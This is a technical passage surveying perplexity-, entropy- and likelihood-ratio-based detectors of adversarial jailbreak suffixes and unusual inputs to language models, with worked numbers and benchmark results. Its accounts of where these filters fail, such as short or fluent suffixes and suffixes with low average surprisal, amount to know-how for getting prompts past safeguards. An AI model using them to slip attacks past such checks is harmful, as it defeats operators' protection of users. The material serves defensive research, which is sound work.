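Windowed perplexity is a compromise, but the operator has to choose the window's length without knowing how long a suffix will be. A sliding window of 100 tokens would give 4.2 nats for either attack, while a five-token window would give a high score to any odd phrase. If the windows don't overlap, the score also depends on where the suffix falls. A suffix split evenly between two 20-token windows gives each a mean of 6 nats, which is a perplexity of about 400, instead of the 8,100 it would produce in a single window. Moving the window one token at a time avoids this.

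Some harmless passages also have high windowed perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false positives. The filter it describes scores only text that an outsider controls, such as a retrieved email. This reduces dilution with little extra computation, because the operator's own instructions no longer count towards the average.

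Another option is to average only the highest errors. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) looks for attacks in the network traffic inside cars, scoring up to ten consecutive packets at a time. It combines the mean of the highest 5% of surprisals with the mean of the highest 3%, because different attacks disturb different shares of the tokens. On one dataset it reached an AUROC of 0.9987, compared with a published 0.9969 for the best earlier detector. It also uses the time between packets and adjusts the scores for each network protocol, so this result doesn't show how much the averaging rule contributed.

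Averaging the highest errors doesn't account for their positions. Five rare names scattered through 100 tokens can score the same as five odd tokens in a row, although only the second pattern looks like a suffix. The highest 5% of a long text also includes ordinary tokens, which still dilute the score somewhat, as in the 7.62 in the table.

### Why short texts have scattered perplexities

Short texts have less stable perplexities than long ones, for the same reason that ten coin tosses give 70% heads far more often than a thousand do. If the surprisals of individual tokens have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and don't depend on each other, the mean over $N$ tokens has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3:

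| Tokens | Standard deviation of the mean | Perplexity one standard deviation below and above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 7 to 55 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 15 to 27 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 18 to 22 |

A threshold at a perplexity of 50 would flag a good many harmless nine-token questions and practically no harmless long texts.

Real tokens do depend on each other. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of this result that allows for that. It covers text that a language model has written and then scores itself. As such a text gets longer, its mean surprisal approaches its average entropy, which is the mean of the entropies at all its positions. The typical gap between the two is

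$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the surprisal at position $n$, going by the predictor's own distribution. If all the $\sigma_n$ are equal, this is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ again. Mudireddy and colleagues also give a bound on large gaps, by a less formal argument: the gap exceeds $\alpha$ times this value with a probability of at most $1/\alpha^2$. For three times the value, that is 11%.

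The theorem doesn't cover text written by people, which is most of what a prompt filter receives. A person may consistently choose words to which the predictor assigns low probability, and then the mean surprisal stays above the average entropy however long the text is. Greater length removes the random variation in perplexity, but two long texts can still settle at different values, even if the model generated both, because the average entropy differs between texts.

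One remedy is to compare each text with others of the same length. *CIG* (2026), which analyses contributions to group discussions, divides the mean surprisal of each contribution by the average for contributions with the same number of tokens. This corrects for the higher average surprisal of short texts, but not for their wider scatter. To get the same false positive rate at every length, an operator also has to divide by the standard deviation at that length, or set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

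Dilution and scatter together can produce patterns that look like a property of attacks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas plotted the perplexity of prompts with adversarial suffixes against their length, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points lay along a straight line, with longer prompts having lower perplexity. A later reproduction with GPT-2 found the same line and traced it to the way perplexity averages over tokens. Let the request have $t_r$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_r$, and the suffix $t_s$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_s$. Over the whole prompt, with $t=t_r+t_s$ tokens, the mean is

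$$\bar{s}=m_r+\frac{t_s}{t}\,(m_s-m_r)$$

If suffixes are all about the same length, longer prompts have longer requests and lower perplexity. The reproduction simulated prompts from only four quantities, the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix, assuming that the request hardly affects how predictable the suffix is. The simulated points closely matched the real ones. The reproduction also included much longer prompts than the original. At nearly 1,000 tokens, prompts with a real suffix became hard to distinguish from prompts with a harmless placeholder in the same position.

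The mean error varies less between long texts, but not by enough to make up for the dilution. With the numbers used above, the suffix raises the mean by $120/t$ nats, while the standard deviation of an ordinary text's mean is $3/\sqrt{t}$. The suffix therefore raises the mean by $40/\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations, which is 4 at 100 tokens, 1.75 at 520 tokens and 1.3 at 1,000 tokens.

### Looking for runs of improbable tokens

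In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) label each token as normal or as part of an attack, instead of using an average or a fixed window. A rare name can have the same surprisal as a token in an adversarial suffix, but the name usually has predictable neighbours. The suffix token is surrounded by other improbable tokens, so the method looks for unbroken runs of them.

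It compares two explanations for each token. If the token is normal, its cost is its surprisal $s_t$ under the predictor. If it belongs to an attack, the method treats it as a random draw from all tokens made up of basic unaccented characters, so its cost is a constant $b$, the logarithm of the number of such tokens. Every switch between the two labels costs an extra $\lambda$. With $c_t=1$ for attack tokens and $c_t=0$ for normal ones, the software finds the labels that minimise

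$$\sum_{t}\big[(1-c_t)\,s_t+c_t\,b\big]+\lambda\sum_{t}\lvert c_{t+1}-c_t\rvert$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $b$ would be 10.8 nats. Another setting, $\mu$, shifts the point at which a token starts to look more like an attack than normal text.

Suppose that this point is 7 nats and that each switch between labels adds a penalty of 20, the value Hu and colleagues used. The 20 suffix tokens at 9 nats total 180 if labelled normal. Labelled as an attack, they total 140, plus 20 for one switch, so the method labels them as an attack. The result is the same whether 80 or 500 ordinary tokens come first. Labelling a rare name in the middle of a text as an attack would reduce its 12 nats to 7, but the two switches would add 40, so it keeps its normal label. The method would also miss a run of nine suffix tokens, because relabelling it saves 18 nats and adds a penalty of 20. It would also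 miss any suffix whose tokens average below 7 nats.

A second version of the method gives each token a probability of belonging to an attack instead of a yes-or-no label, and gives the whole prompt a probability of containing at least one such token. Both versions run in time proportional to the length of the text. Hu and colleagues exclude the first token, which often looked like an attack because nothing comes before it.

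Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 suffixes made by automated search, with the smallest GPT-2 as the predictor. The attack prompts were ordinary-language requests with these suffixes, and the normal prompts were requests without them. The method classified every prompt correctly. With a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the predictor, it also found 99.7% of the individual attack tokens, and 99.95% of the tokens it labelled as part of an attack were labelled correctly. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for each predictor to maximise the overlap between labelled and actual attack tokens, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

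The test was easy. Its normal prompts were plain English requests, without the code or web addresses that cause problems for windowed perplexity, and its suffixes came from a search that did not optimize for readability. Hu and colleagues say the method may need revising if attackers generate suffixes differently.

### Adding up small deviations

Some newer searches produce suffixes that read like ordinary language, so no single token or short window stands out. A detector can still look for a long series of small deviations. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) treats this as change-point detection, the statistical problem of finding where a sequence's behavior changes. It uses the entropy of the target model's own predictions instead of surprisal. In the paper's data, users' requests had entropies similar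 to those of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. Suffixes often raised the entropy and kept it high.

**Baseline.** The software computes the entropy at every position of the system prompt and takes the median, $\hat\mu_0$. To get the scale, $\hat\sigma_0$, it takes the median distance of the entropies from $\hat\mu_0$ and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes the scale equal to the standard deviation if the entropies are normally distributed. A few extreme values hardly affect either number.

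**Standardising.** For each token of the user's message, the software subtracts the baseline from the entropy and divides by the scale:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

A $Z_t$ of 0 means that the predictor is as uncertain as it typically was on the system prompt.

**Accumulation.** The detector adds up these values with a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The total starts at $W_0=0$ and never goes below zero:

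$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The total grows only when the deviations exceed a constant $k$, called the slack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use $k=0$ in their main experiments.

The detector raises an alarm as soon as $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began just after the last position where $W_t$ was zero. The score for the whole prompt is the highest value $W_t$ reaches.

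Suppose that the system prompt has a median entropy of 2 nats and a scale of 1, and that $h$ is 4. For six tokens with invented entropies, the detector computes:

| Token | Entropy | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at token 6, and the estimated onset is token 4. No single token's value reached the threshold. Token 2 did not contribute to the alarm, because the low value after it returned the total to zero. With a slack of 0.5, the total would have reached only 3.0, too low for an alarm.

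The final score of 4.5 is the sum of the last three values of $Z_t$. In general, the highest value of $W_t$ is the largest total of $Z_t$ over any unbroken run of tokens. CUSUM therefore works like a window of any length that sums the deviations instead of averaging them. The method of Hu and colleagues works in much the same way, since it flags a run when the total gain from flagging it exceeds the penalty for switching.

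Real thresholds are much higher. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Alshaalan and Rodrigues show curves with a threshold of 43.9, so the tokens in a 20-token suffix would have to average about 2.2 scale units above the baseline to reach it. The total rose abruptly for suffixes from the basic search and more gradually for the fluent ones.

The accumulated total can also grow large on long, harmless messages. If a message's style leaves the predictor slightly more uncertain than the system prompt does, say by 0.1 units per token, the total reaches 44 after about 440 tokens. Random variation alone can raise the total nearly as high. If the standardised values were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest total over 1,000 tokens would average about 40. A positive slack counters both effects, but it also discards the small deviations that the method is meant to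 collect.

### How much accumulation helps

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six chat models, using 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign prompts for each. The attacks came from five automated methods, some of which aim only to make the target comply, while others also try to keep the text fluent. The benign prompts came in equal numbers from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a collection of varied instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the benign prompts to match the perplexity distribution of three of the more fluent attack methods. Because of this matching, whole-text perplexity scored at chance, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.51, so these results don't measure how well it works on ordinary traffic.

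Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$ of precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector flags. On a benchmark that is half attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Whole-text perplexity scored the same on all six models, so 0.67 is the baseline for the figures below.

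For windowed perplexity, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and kept the best for each model:

| Model | Best window (tokens) | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CUSUM, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CUSUM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
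| Vicuna 13B | 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CUSUM was clearly better on both Llama models and about equal on Vicuna 7B, where its AUROC was lower. The other gains are harder to trust because CUSUM's F1 varied between tests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues split the prompts into five parts, chose the threshold on four and tested on the fifth, and the F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five tests. Using a window of one token is the same as taking the maximum, and on two models it beat every longer window. The 20-token window was the worst choice on all six models.

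A further experiment on Llama 2 7B separated the effect of accumulation from the choice of what to accumulate:

| Rule | Surprisal, F1 | Surprisal, AUROC | Entropy, F1 | Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy, while using surprisal instead of entropy within CUSUM raised it by about 0.06. The best fixed window for surprisal reached only 0.737. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still used the entropy version everywhere else because it allows a baseline from the system prompt, which they say surprisal does not. It isn't obvious why surprisal wouldn't, since system prompt tokens have surprisals too. Surprisal is therefore the better option to try first when building such a detector.

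F1 also depended on the slack $k$. Raising $k$ to 0.5 lowered F1 on both Vicuna models to about 0.70, below that of windowed perplexity. Lowering it to −0.5 raised F1 on every model, to between 0.81 and 0.86, but this setting adds 0.5 to the score for every token, however ordinary, so the score partly measures length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts to the attacks by perplexity, not by length, so some of the gain could come from a difference in length. A comparison with a score based on length alone would show whether it does.

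Most of CUSUM's advantage disappeared when the attacks came from an unfamiliar method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using four attack methods and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each method. With $k=0$, CUSUM got an average F1 of 0.47 and the best windowed perplexity got 0.48. Both are low partly because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 benign prompts, which lowers precision. With $k=-0.5$, CUSUM was slightly ahead, at 0.51. An operator rarely knows which method an attacker will use, so these results probably reflect real use better than the main results do.

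CUSUM had an advantage over windowed perplexity when benign text was harder to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the benign prompts with ones whose perplexities were about three times as high as those of the fluent attacks, and set the thresholds again. Averaged over the six models, CUSUM's F1 rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, while windowed perplexity's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. In an earlier, smaller version of this test, windowed perplexity with a 15-token window flagged 99% of the benign prompts at the threshold with the best F1, while CUSUM flagged 18% of them and caught 84% of the attacks. Benign text that is difficult throughout has high perplexity in every window, but its entropy apparently didn't stay above the baseline the way a suffix's did.

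Alshaalan and Rodrigues also checked where in the prompt the alarms occurred. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off CUSUM were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign. CUSUM never raised an alarm before the suffix began. For windowed perplexity, alarms that came only inside the suffix made up 17% to 46% of the total, depending on the window, because many windows also covered the end of the request. These figures don't measure how close the estimated onset was to the true one. Combined with the F1 of 0.82, the CUSUM figures imply that it caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged roughly 22% of the benign prompts. That false positive rate is far too high for a detector that blocks prompts on its own.

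### Deciding when to call a safety classifier

A detector with many false positives can still save money if it only decides which prompts are checked further. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used CUSUM to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt in these tests. The software sends it a prompt only if the prompt's CUSUM score passes a threshold, and treats all other prompts as safe. They tested this on 17,297 prompts, 724 of which (4.2%) had adversarial suffixes.

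| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls to Llama Guard saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Llama Guard alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| With CUSUM as the gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With windowed perplexity as the gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Second version of Llama Guard alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | none |
| With CUSUM as the gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
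| With windowed perplexity as the gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

Because the gate can only remove alarms, it can raise precision but never recall. With the first version of Llama Guard, the fall in recall from 0.85 to 0.82 means about 20 more missed attacks. F1 does not reflect this loss because precision rose at the same time. The savings are the largest at which F1, rounded to two decimals, stayed at its best value. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were 22.3% for the first version and 16.7% for the second.

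For anyone copying this set-up, a more serious gap is that the test included only attacks with suffixes. A plainly worded request for something forbidden is unlikely to raise the entropy, so the gate may treat it as safe and not pass it to Llama Guard, which exists largely to catch such requests. The gate therefore makes sense only alongside another check for plainly worded requests, which would reduce the savings.

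### Classifying a finished text or warning in time

A prompt filter can read the whole prompt before the target model starts to answer, so it makes little difference whether the alarm comes at the third token of a suffix or the last. Timing matters when a detector monitors text that a model is still writing, because an alarm at the end is too late to prevent anything.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between classifying a finished response, detecting a failure that has already begun, and warning before it begins. The paper studies responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models tested, but by then the model had already wasted the whole response. A high AUROC on finished texts therefore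 does not show that a detector can warn in time.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a model begins to make things up. It, too, objects to judging token-level detectors almost entirely by AUROC, and instead measures the delay before the alarm. A CUSUM detector that assumed its 33 input signals were normally distributed had a delay of 41 tokens, far above the theoretical minimum, because that assumption fit the signals poorly.

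## Correcting for text that is easy or hard to predict in itself

A text can have a low prediction error because it resembles the predictor's training data, or because it is so repetitive that almost any language model would predict it well. A list of surnames can have a high error even if it comes from the normal source. Only error caused by a poor fit between predictor and source indicates an unusual input, so a detector has to separate it from error caused by the text being hard to predict in itself.

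### Entropy plus divergence

Let $q$ be the source of a text $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the source produces it. Adding and subtracting $\ln q(x)$ splits the surprisal under the predictor $p$ into two parts:

$$-\ln p(x)=-\ln q(x)+\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Averaging over many texts from $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[-\ln p(x)\big]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the source, the average surprisal that even a perfect predictor of $q$ would have. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal from using $p$ instead. It is zero if $p$ matches $q$ and positive otherwise. All values below are per token.

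Suppose that normal text has an entropy of 2.9 nats and a divergence of 0.1, so its average prediction error is 3.0 nats, a perplexity of 20. An unfamiliar source, such as a program that writes status messages, has an entropy of 1.2 and a divergence of 0.9, so its average error is 2.1 nats, a perplexity of 8. The predictor fits this source far worse, yet a detector that flags high perplexity would rank its messages as less unusual than normal text.

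A better predictor doesn't solve the problem, because improving it on normal text can remove only the 0.1. Suppose a normal source picks each token independently, choosing "A" half the time and each of 100 other tokens with probability 0.005. A perfect predictor averages 3.0 nats per token on this source's text, but only 0.69 on text consisting entirely of "A". The source produces such a text only about once in a million 20-token texts, yet no text of that length scores lower, because every other one is individually even less probable.

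The same effect explains why OLMo2-13B gave a repetitive continuation one of the lowest perplexities in its comparison. It is probably also one reason Otsu and colleagues' detector failed on one set of security logs, where the attack was easier to predict than many normal entries.

### Images that scored below the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, demonstrated the problem in models that assign probabilities to images. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained another on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured error as surprisal in bits, divided by the number of values in the image.

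| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with no variation | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The house numbers had a lower error than even the images the model had trained on, which averaged 3.386. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so outliers did not cause the gap. The gap was there throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models didn't remove it. It also appeared with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the lower error.

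Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by how much the images vary. If two sources $q$ and $r$ have the same average image $x_0$, the difference between their expected log-probabilities is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_r[\ln p(x)]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big\{\nabla^2\ln p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_r)\big\}$$

Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe how widely each source's images spread around the average, $\nabla^2\ln p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the model's log-probability at that average, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so a source with less spread gets a higher log-probability. The two collections had similar averages, but the house numbers varied less in all three colour channels, with total variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the other collection.

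The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, and its strongest result covers only a simplified version of the model. For that version, it implies that the model will rank the images wrongly whatever parameters training produces. An experiment also supports the explanation. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, lowered the model's error on them. Low variance in images has the same effect as low entropy in text.

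### What a perfect model leaves undecided

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model of normal inputs would not determine which inputs are anomalous. Suppose that normal inputs follow a bell curve and an operator wants to treat 95% of them as normal. The operator could flag the two tails, or a thin strip within about 0.06 standard deviations of the centre. Either choice can flag 5% of normal inputs, and the distribution itself doesn't favour one over the other.

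The usual reason for flagging the tails is that the density, the probability per unit of length, is lowest there. But density depends on how one describes the input. Take squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1. Measured by side, the density is 1 everywhere. Measured by area, it is 5 for a square with a side of 0.1 and about 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9. The squares are the same, but one measurement makes large squares look unusual and the other doesn't. In general, if an invertible function $f$ changes the description, then

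$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so the density falls wherever $f$ stretches the space. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable $f$ makes the density equal everywhere, and that another can reverse the ranking. They conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what counts as an anomaly.

Their argument covers continuous inputs, but text is discrete. Relabelling texts one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities, so total surprisal doesn't have this problem. Mean surprisal per token has a version of it, because the number of tokens depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two texts have total surprisals of 300 and 200 nats. If one tokeniser cuts them into 100 and 50 tokens, their means are 3.0 and 4.0 nats per token. If another cuts each into 80 tokens, the means are 3.75 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking. The point about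 the 95% region also applies to text without modification.

### Flagging scores that are too low

The simplest correction is to flag text that is suspiciously easy to predict as well as text that is hard to predict. The score becomes the distance between a text's mean surprisal and the normal average $\mu_0$:

$$\text{score}(x)=\left|\bar{s}(x)-\mu_0\right|$$

This is a typicality test, which relies on the fact that the most probable single outcome can be quite unlike the usual ones. For example, a standard bell curve in 100 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all draws from it lie about 10 units away. Le Lan and Dinh credit Nalisnick and others with proposing the test for this reason. The text made up only of "A" now scores 2.3 and the status messages score 0.9, so both stand out if the texts are long enough for their averages to be stable.

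The test still doesn't separate entropy from divergence. A source with an entropy of 2.1 nats and a divergence of 0.9 has an average prediction error of 3.0, the same as normal text. Pooling many inputs from it wouldn't help, because their average would only get closer to 3.0. If the errors of its texts also vary less than those of normal texts, they would on average be nearer to 3.0, which could push the AUROC below 0.5.

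A two-sided test is also less sensitive to unusually high scores. If scores for ordinary 100-token texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate flags everything above 3.49 nats. A two-sided test has to divide the 5% between the two ends, which raises its upper limit to 3.59 nats. An operator who cares only about gibberish would therefore be better off with the one-sided test.

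Le Lan and Dinh show that the typicality of continuous inputs also depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Changing the coordinates so that the density is the same everywhere makes every input exactly typical, so the test flags none.

### Subtracting a background model

Another correction removes the entropy instead of assuming that it stays close to a normal value. It needs a second model, the background model $b$, which predicts text in general instead of the normal source in particular. The score is the mean surprisal under the predictor minus the mean surprisal under the background model. For a text of $T$ tokens, this is

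$$R(x)=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{b(x)}{p(x)}$$

Its expected value for text from $q$ follows from applying the earlier formula to each model:

$$\big[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]-\big[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)$$

Both models score the same tokens, so the entropy cancels for every individual text. A rare name to which both models assign the same low probability adds nothing to the score. The score therefore measures how much worse the predictor fits the source than the background model does.

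Ren, Liu, Fertig and colleagues introduced this likelihood ratio for genome sequences in 2019. Their background model represents statistics that normal and unusual sequences share. Other researchers have used data compression as the background, or a model trained on random combinations of words. The choice matters, as these invented sources show:

| Source | Entropy | Divergence from predictor | Mean surprisal | Typicality score | Divergence from background | Ratio score |
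|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Status messages | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Source that typicality misses | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A threshold of 0.25 on the ratio detects both of the unfamiliar sources that plain surprisal misses. It doesn't detect the gibberish, whose mean surprisal is three times the normal value, because the background model predicts gibberish as badly as the predictor does. The ratio is therefore suited to text from another source of ordinary language, but plain surprisal is better for detecting text that fits no source.

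The ratio also resolves part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection. Changing the description of a continuous input multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The choice of background model is now the assumption about what counts as an anomaly. If $p$ matched the normal source exactly and $b$ matched the unusual one, no score could separate the two sources better than the ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that unusual text consists of tokens drawn uniformly at random.

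A model trained on much of the web can be a poor predictor because it has learned to predict even rare sources well, but this seems to make it useful as a background. Suppose a source makes up one-millionth of the training text. By the earlier mixture calculation, an ideal background model's divergence for that source is at most 0.035 nats per token over 400 tokens. If the source's divergence from the predictor is 0.9 nats per token, its ratio score is at least 0.865. Over 10 tokens, the limit on the background's divergence rises to 1.38 nats per token, which is more than 0.9, so the calculation no longer guarantees a positive score. Short inputs are therefore harder for the ratio too.

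### A fine-tuned model and its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, apply the ratio to a pair of models that many operators already have. The background is a pretrained language model, and the predictor is the same model after further training on normal text:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

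A high value means that fine-tuning has made the text less probable, or at least hasn't raised its probability as much as it did for normal text. An operator who has both models needs no further training, only a pass through each. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned separately for each dataset:

| Normal text | Unusual text | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
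| 20 Newsgroups, online discussions | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD, requests to an assistant | Requests outside its tasks | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant | Two held-out kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | Requests outside its 150 categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
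| Enron, ordinary emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin, ordinary emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 to length, although it looks like an extreme case of the image result. Their plain likelihood is a product over all tokens, so it falls with every extra token, and the discussion posts are much longer than the film-review sentences. Dividing by the number of tokens would probably remove much of this effect. Going by their notation, the plain likelihood also comes from the base model, which was not fine-tuned on the normal text, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the ratio from that of fine-tuning.

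The paper doesn't divide the ratio by the number of tokens either, so length may also have helped it. With the invented values above, a normal post of 300 tokens has a total of −150 nats, while a normal sentence of 20 tokens has −10. The sentence would look less normal just because it is short. Perfect separation of long posts from short sentences is therefore weaker evidence than the results on assistant requests, where the texts are more alike. On those requests, the ratio did better than plain likelihood in all three datasets. On CLINC150, it lowered the FPR95 from 0.538 to 0.384, which is still too high for most uses. A method that used the category labels reached an AUROC of 0.982.

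Jin and colleagues had earlier computed the ratio with GPT-2 and found that it performed worse than another method that needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-2 was too small. With their larger models, the ratio beat that method, but only by 0.917 to 0.902 on CLINC150, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The ratio's assumption fails on spam. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and the SpamAssassin emails contain a lot of header data, so neither is the natural language that the base model represents. On the text messages, the larger model's ratio did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.810. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the background model on spam, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose to at least 0.998 on all three collections. That is close to what the Neyman–Pearson lemma would suggest, but this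 fine-tuning requires examples of the unusual source.

The ratio worked less well on questions. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, it did worse than chance at distinguishing maths problems from two sets of general questions, with AUROCs of 0.214 and 0.130. With a version fine-tuned for law, it scored 0.246 and 0.387 on the same two sets. On a third set, about everyday physical tasks, it scored above 0.92 with both models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to questions being short and limited in content. As with chat models, fine-tuning may also have taught these models to answer questions rather than predict them.

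Their remedy is to score the fine-tuned model's answer. The maths model, for instance, responded to a simple factual question with needless calculations. The ratio for the answer alone gave AUROCs of 0.638 and 0.614 for the maths model and 0.908 and 0.888 for the law model. The ratio for the answer given the question worked better for maths, at 0.739 and 0.751, but failed for law, at 0.392 and 0.131. An operator would have to test which version works for a particular model. Both versions also require the target model to answer before the detector can flag a prompt, so neither can keep a harmful prompt from reaching the target.

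### Comparing a token with its alternatives

The corrections above work on whole texts. A detector can also correct each token for how uncertain the predictor was at that position. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, start from the observation that every hand of cards in bridge is extremely improbable, yet no particular hand is odd, because all hands are equally improbable. Their measure adds up how far the more probable tokens exceed the one that came:

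$$\xi(x_t)=\sum_{v\in V}\max\big(0,\;p(v\mid x_{<t})-p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The most probable token always has an oddballness of 0, and a token with probability 0 has an oddballness of 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, their oddballness values are 0, 0.45 and 0.85. A token with probability 0.01 scores 0.98 if the only alternative has probability 0.99, but 0 if 99 other tokens are equally likely. An unexpected word between "New" and "City", where "York" is nearly certain, therefore scores high, while a village name scores low where many names would fit.

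Graliński and colleagues tested how well oddballness finds grammatical errors in essays by learners of English. Each method flags individual words, using a threshold tuned on separate essays. The table shows $F_{0.5}$ scores as percentages; $F_{0.5}$ resembles F1 but weights precision more than recall.

| Predictor | Low probability | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 37.74 | 39.19 |
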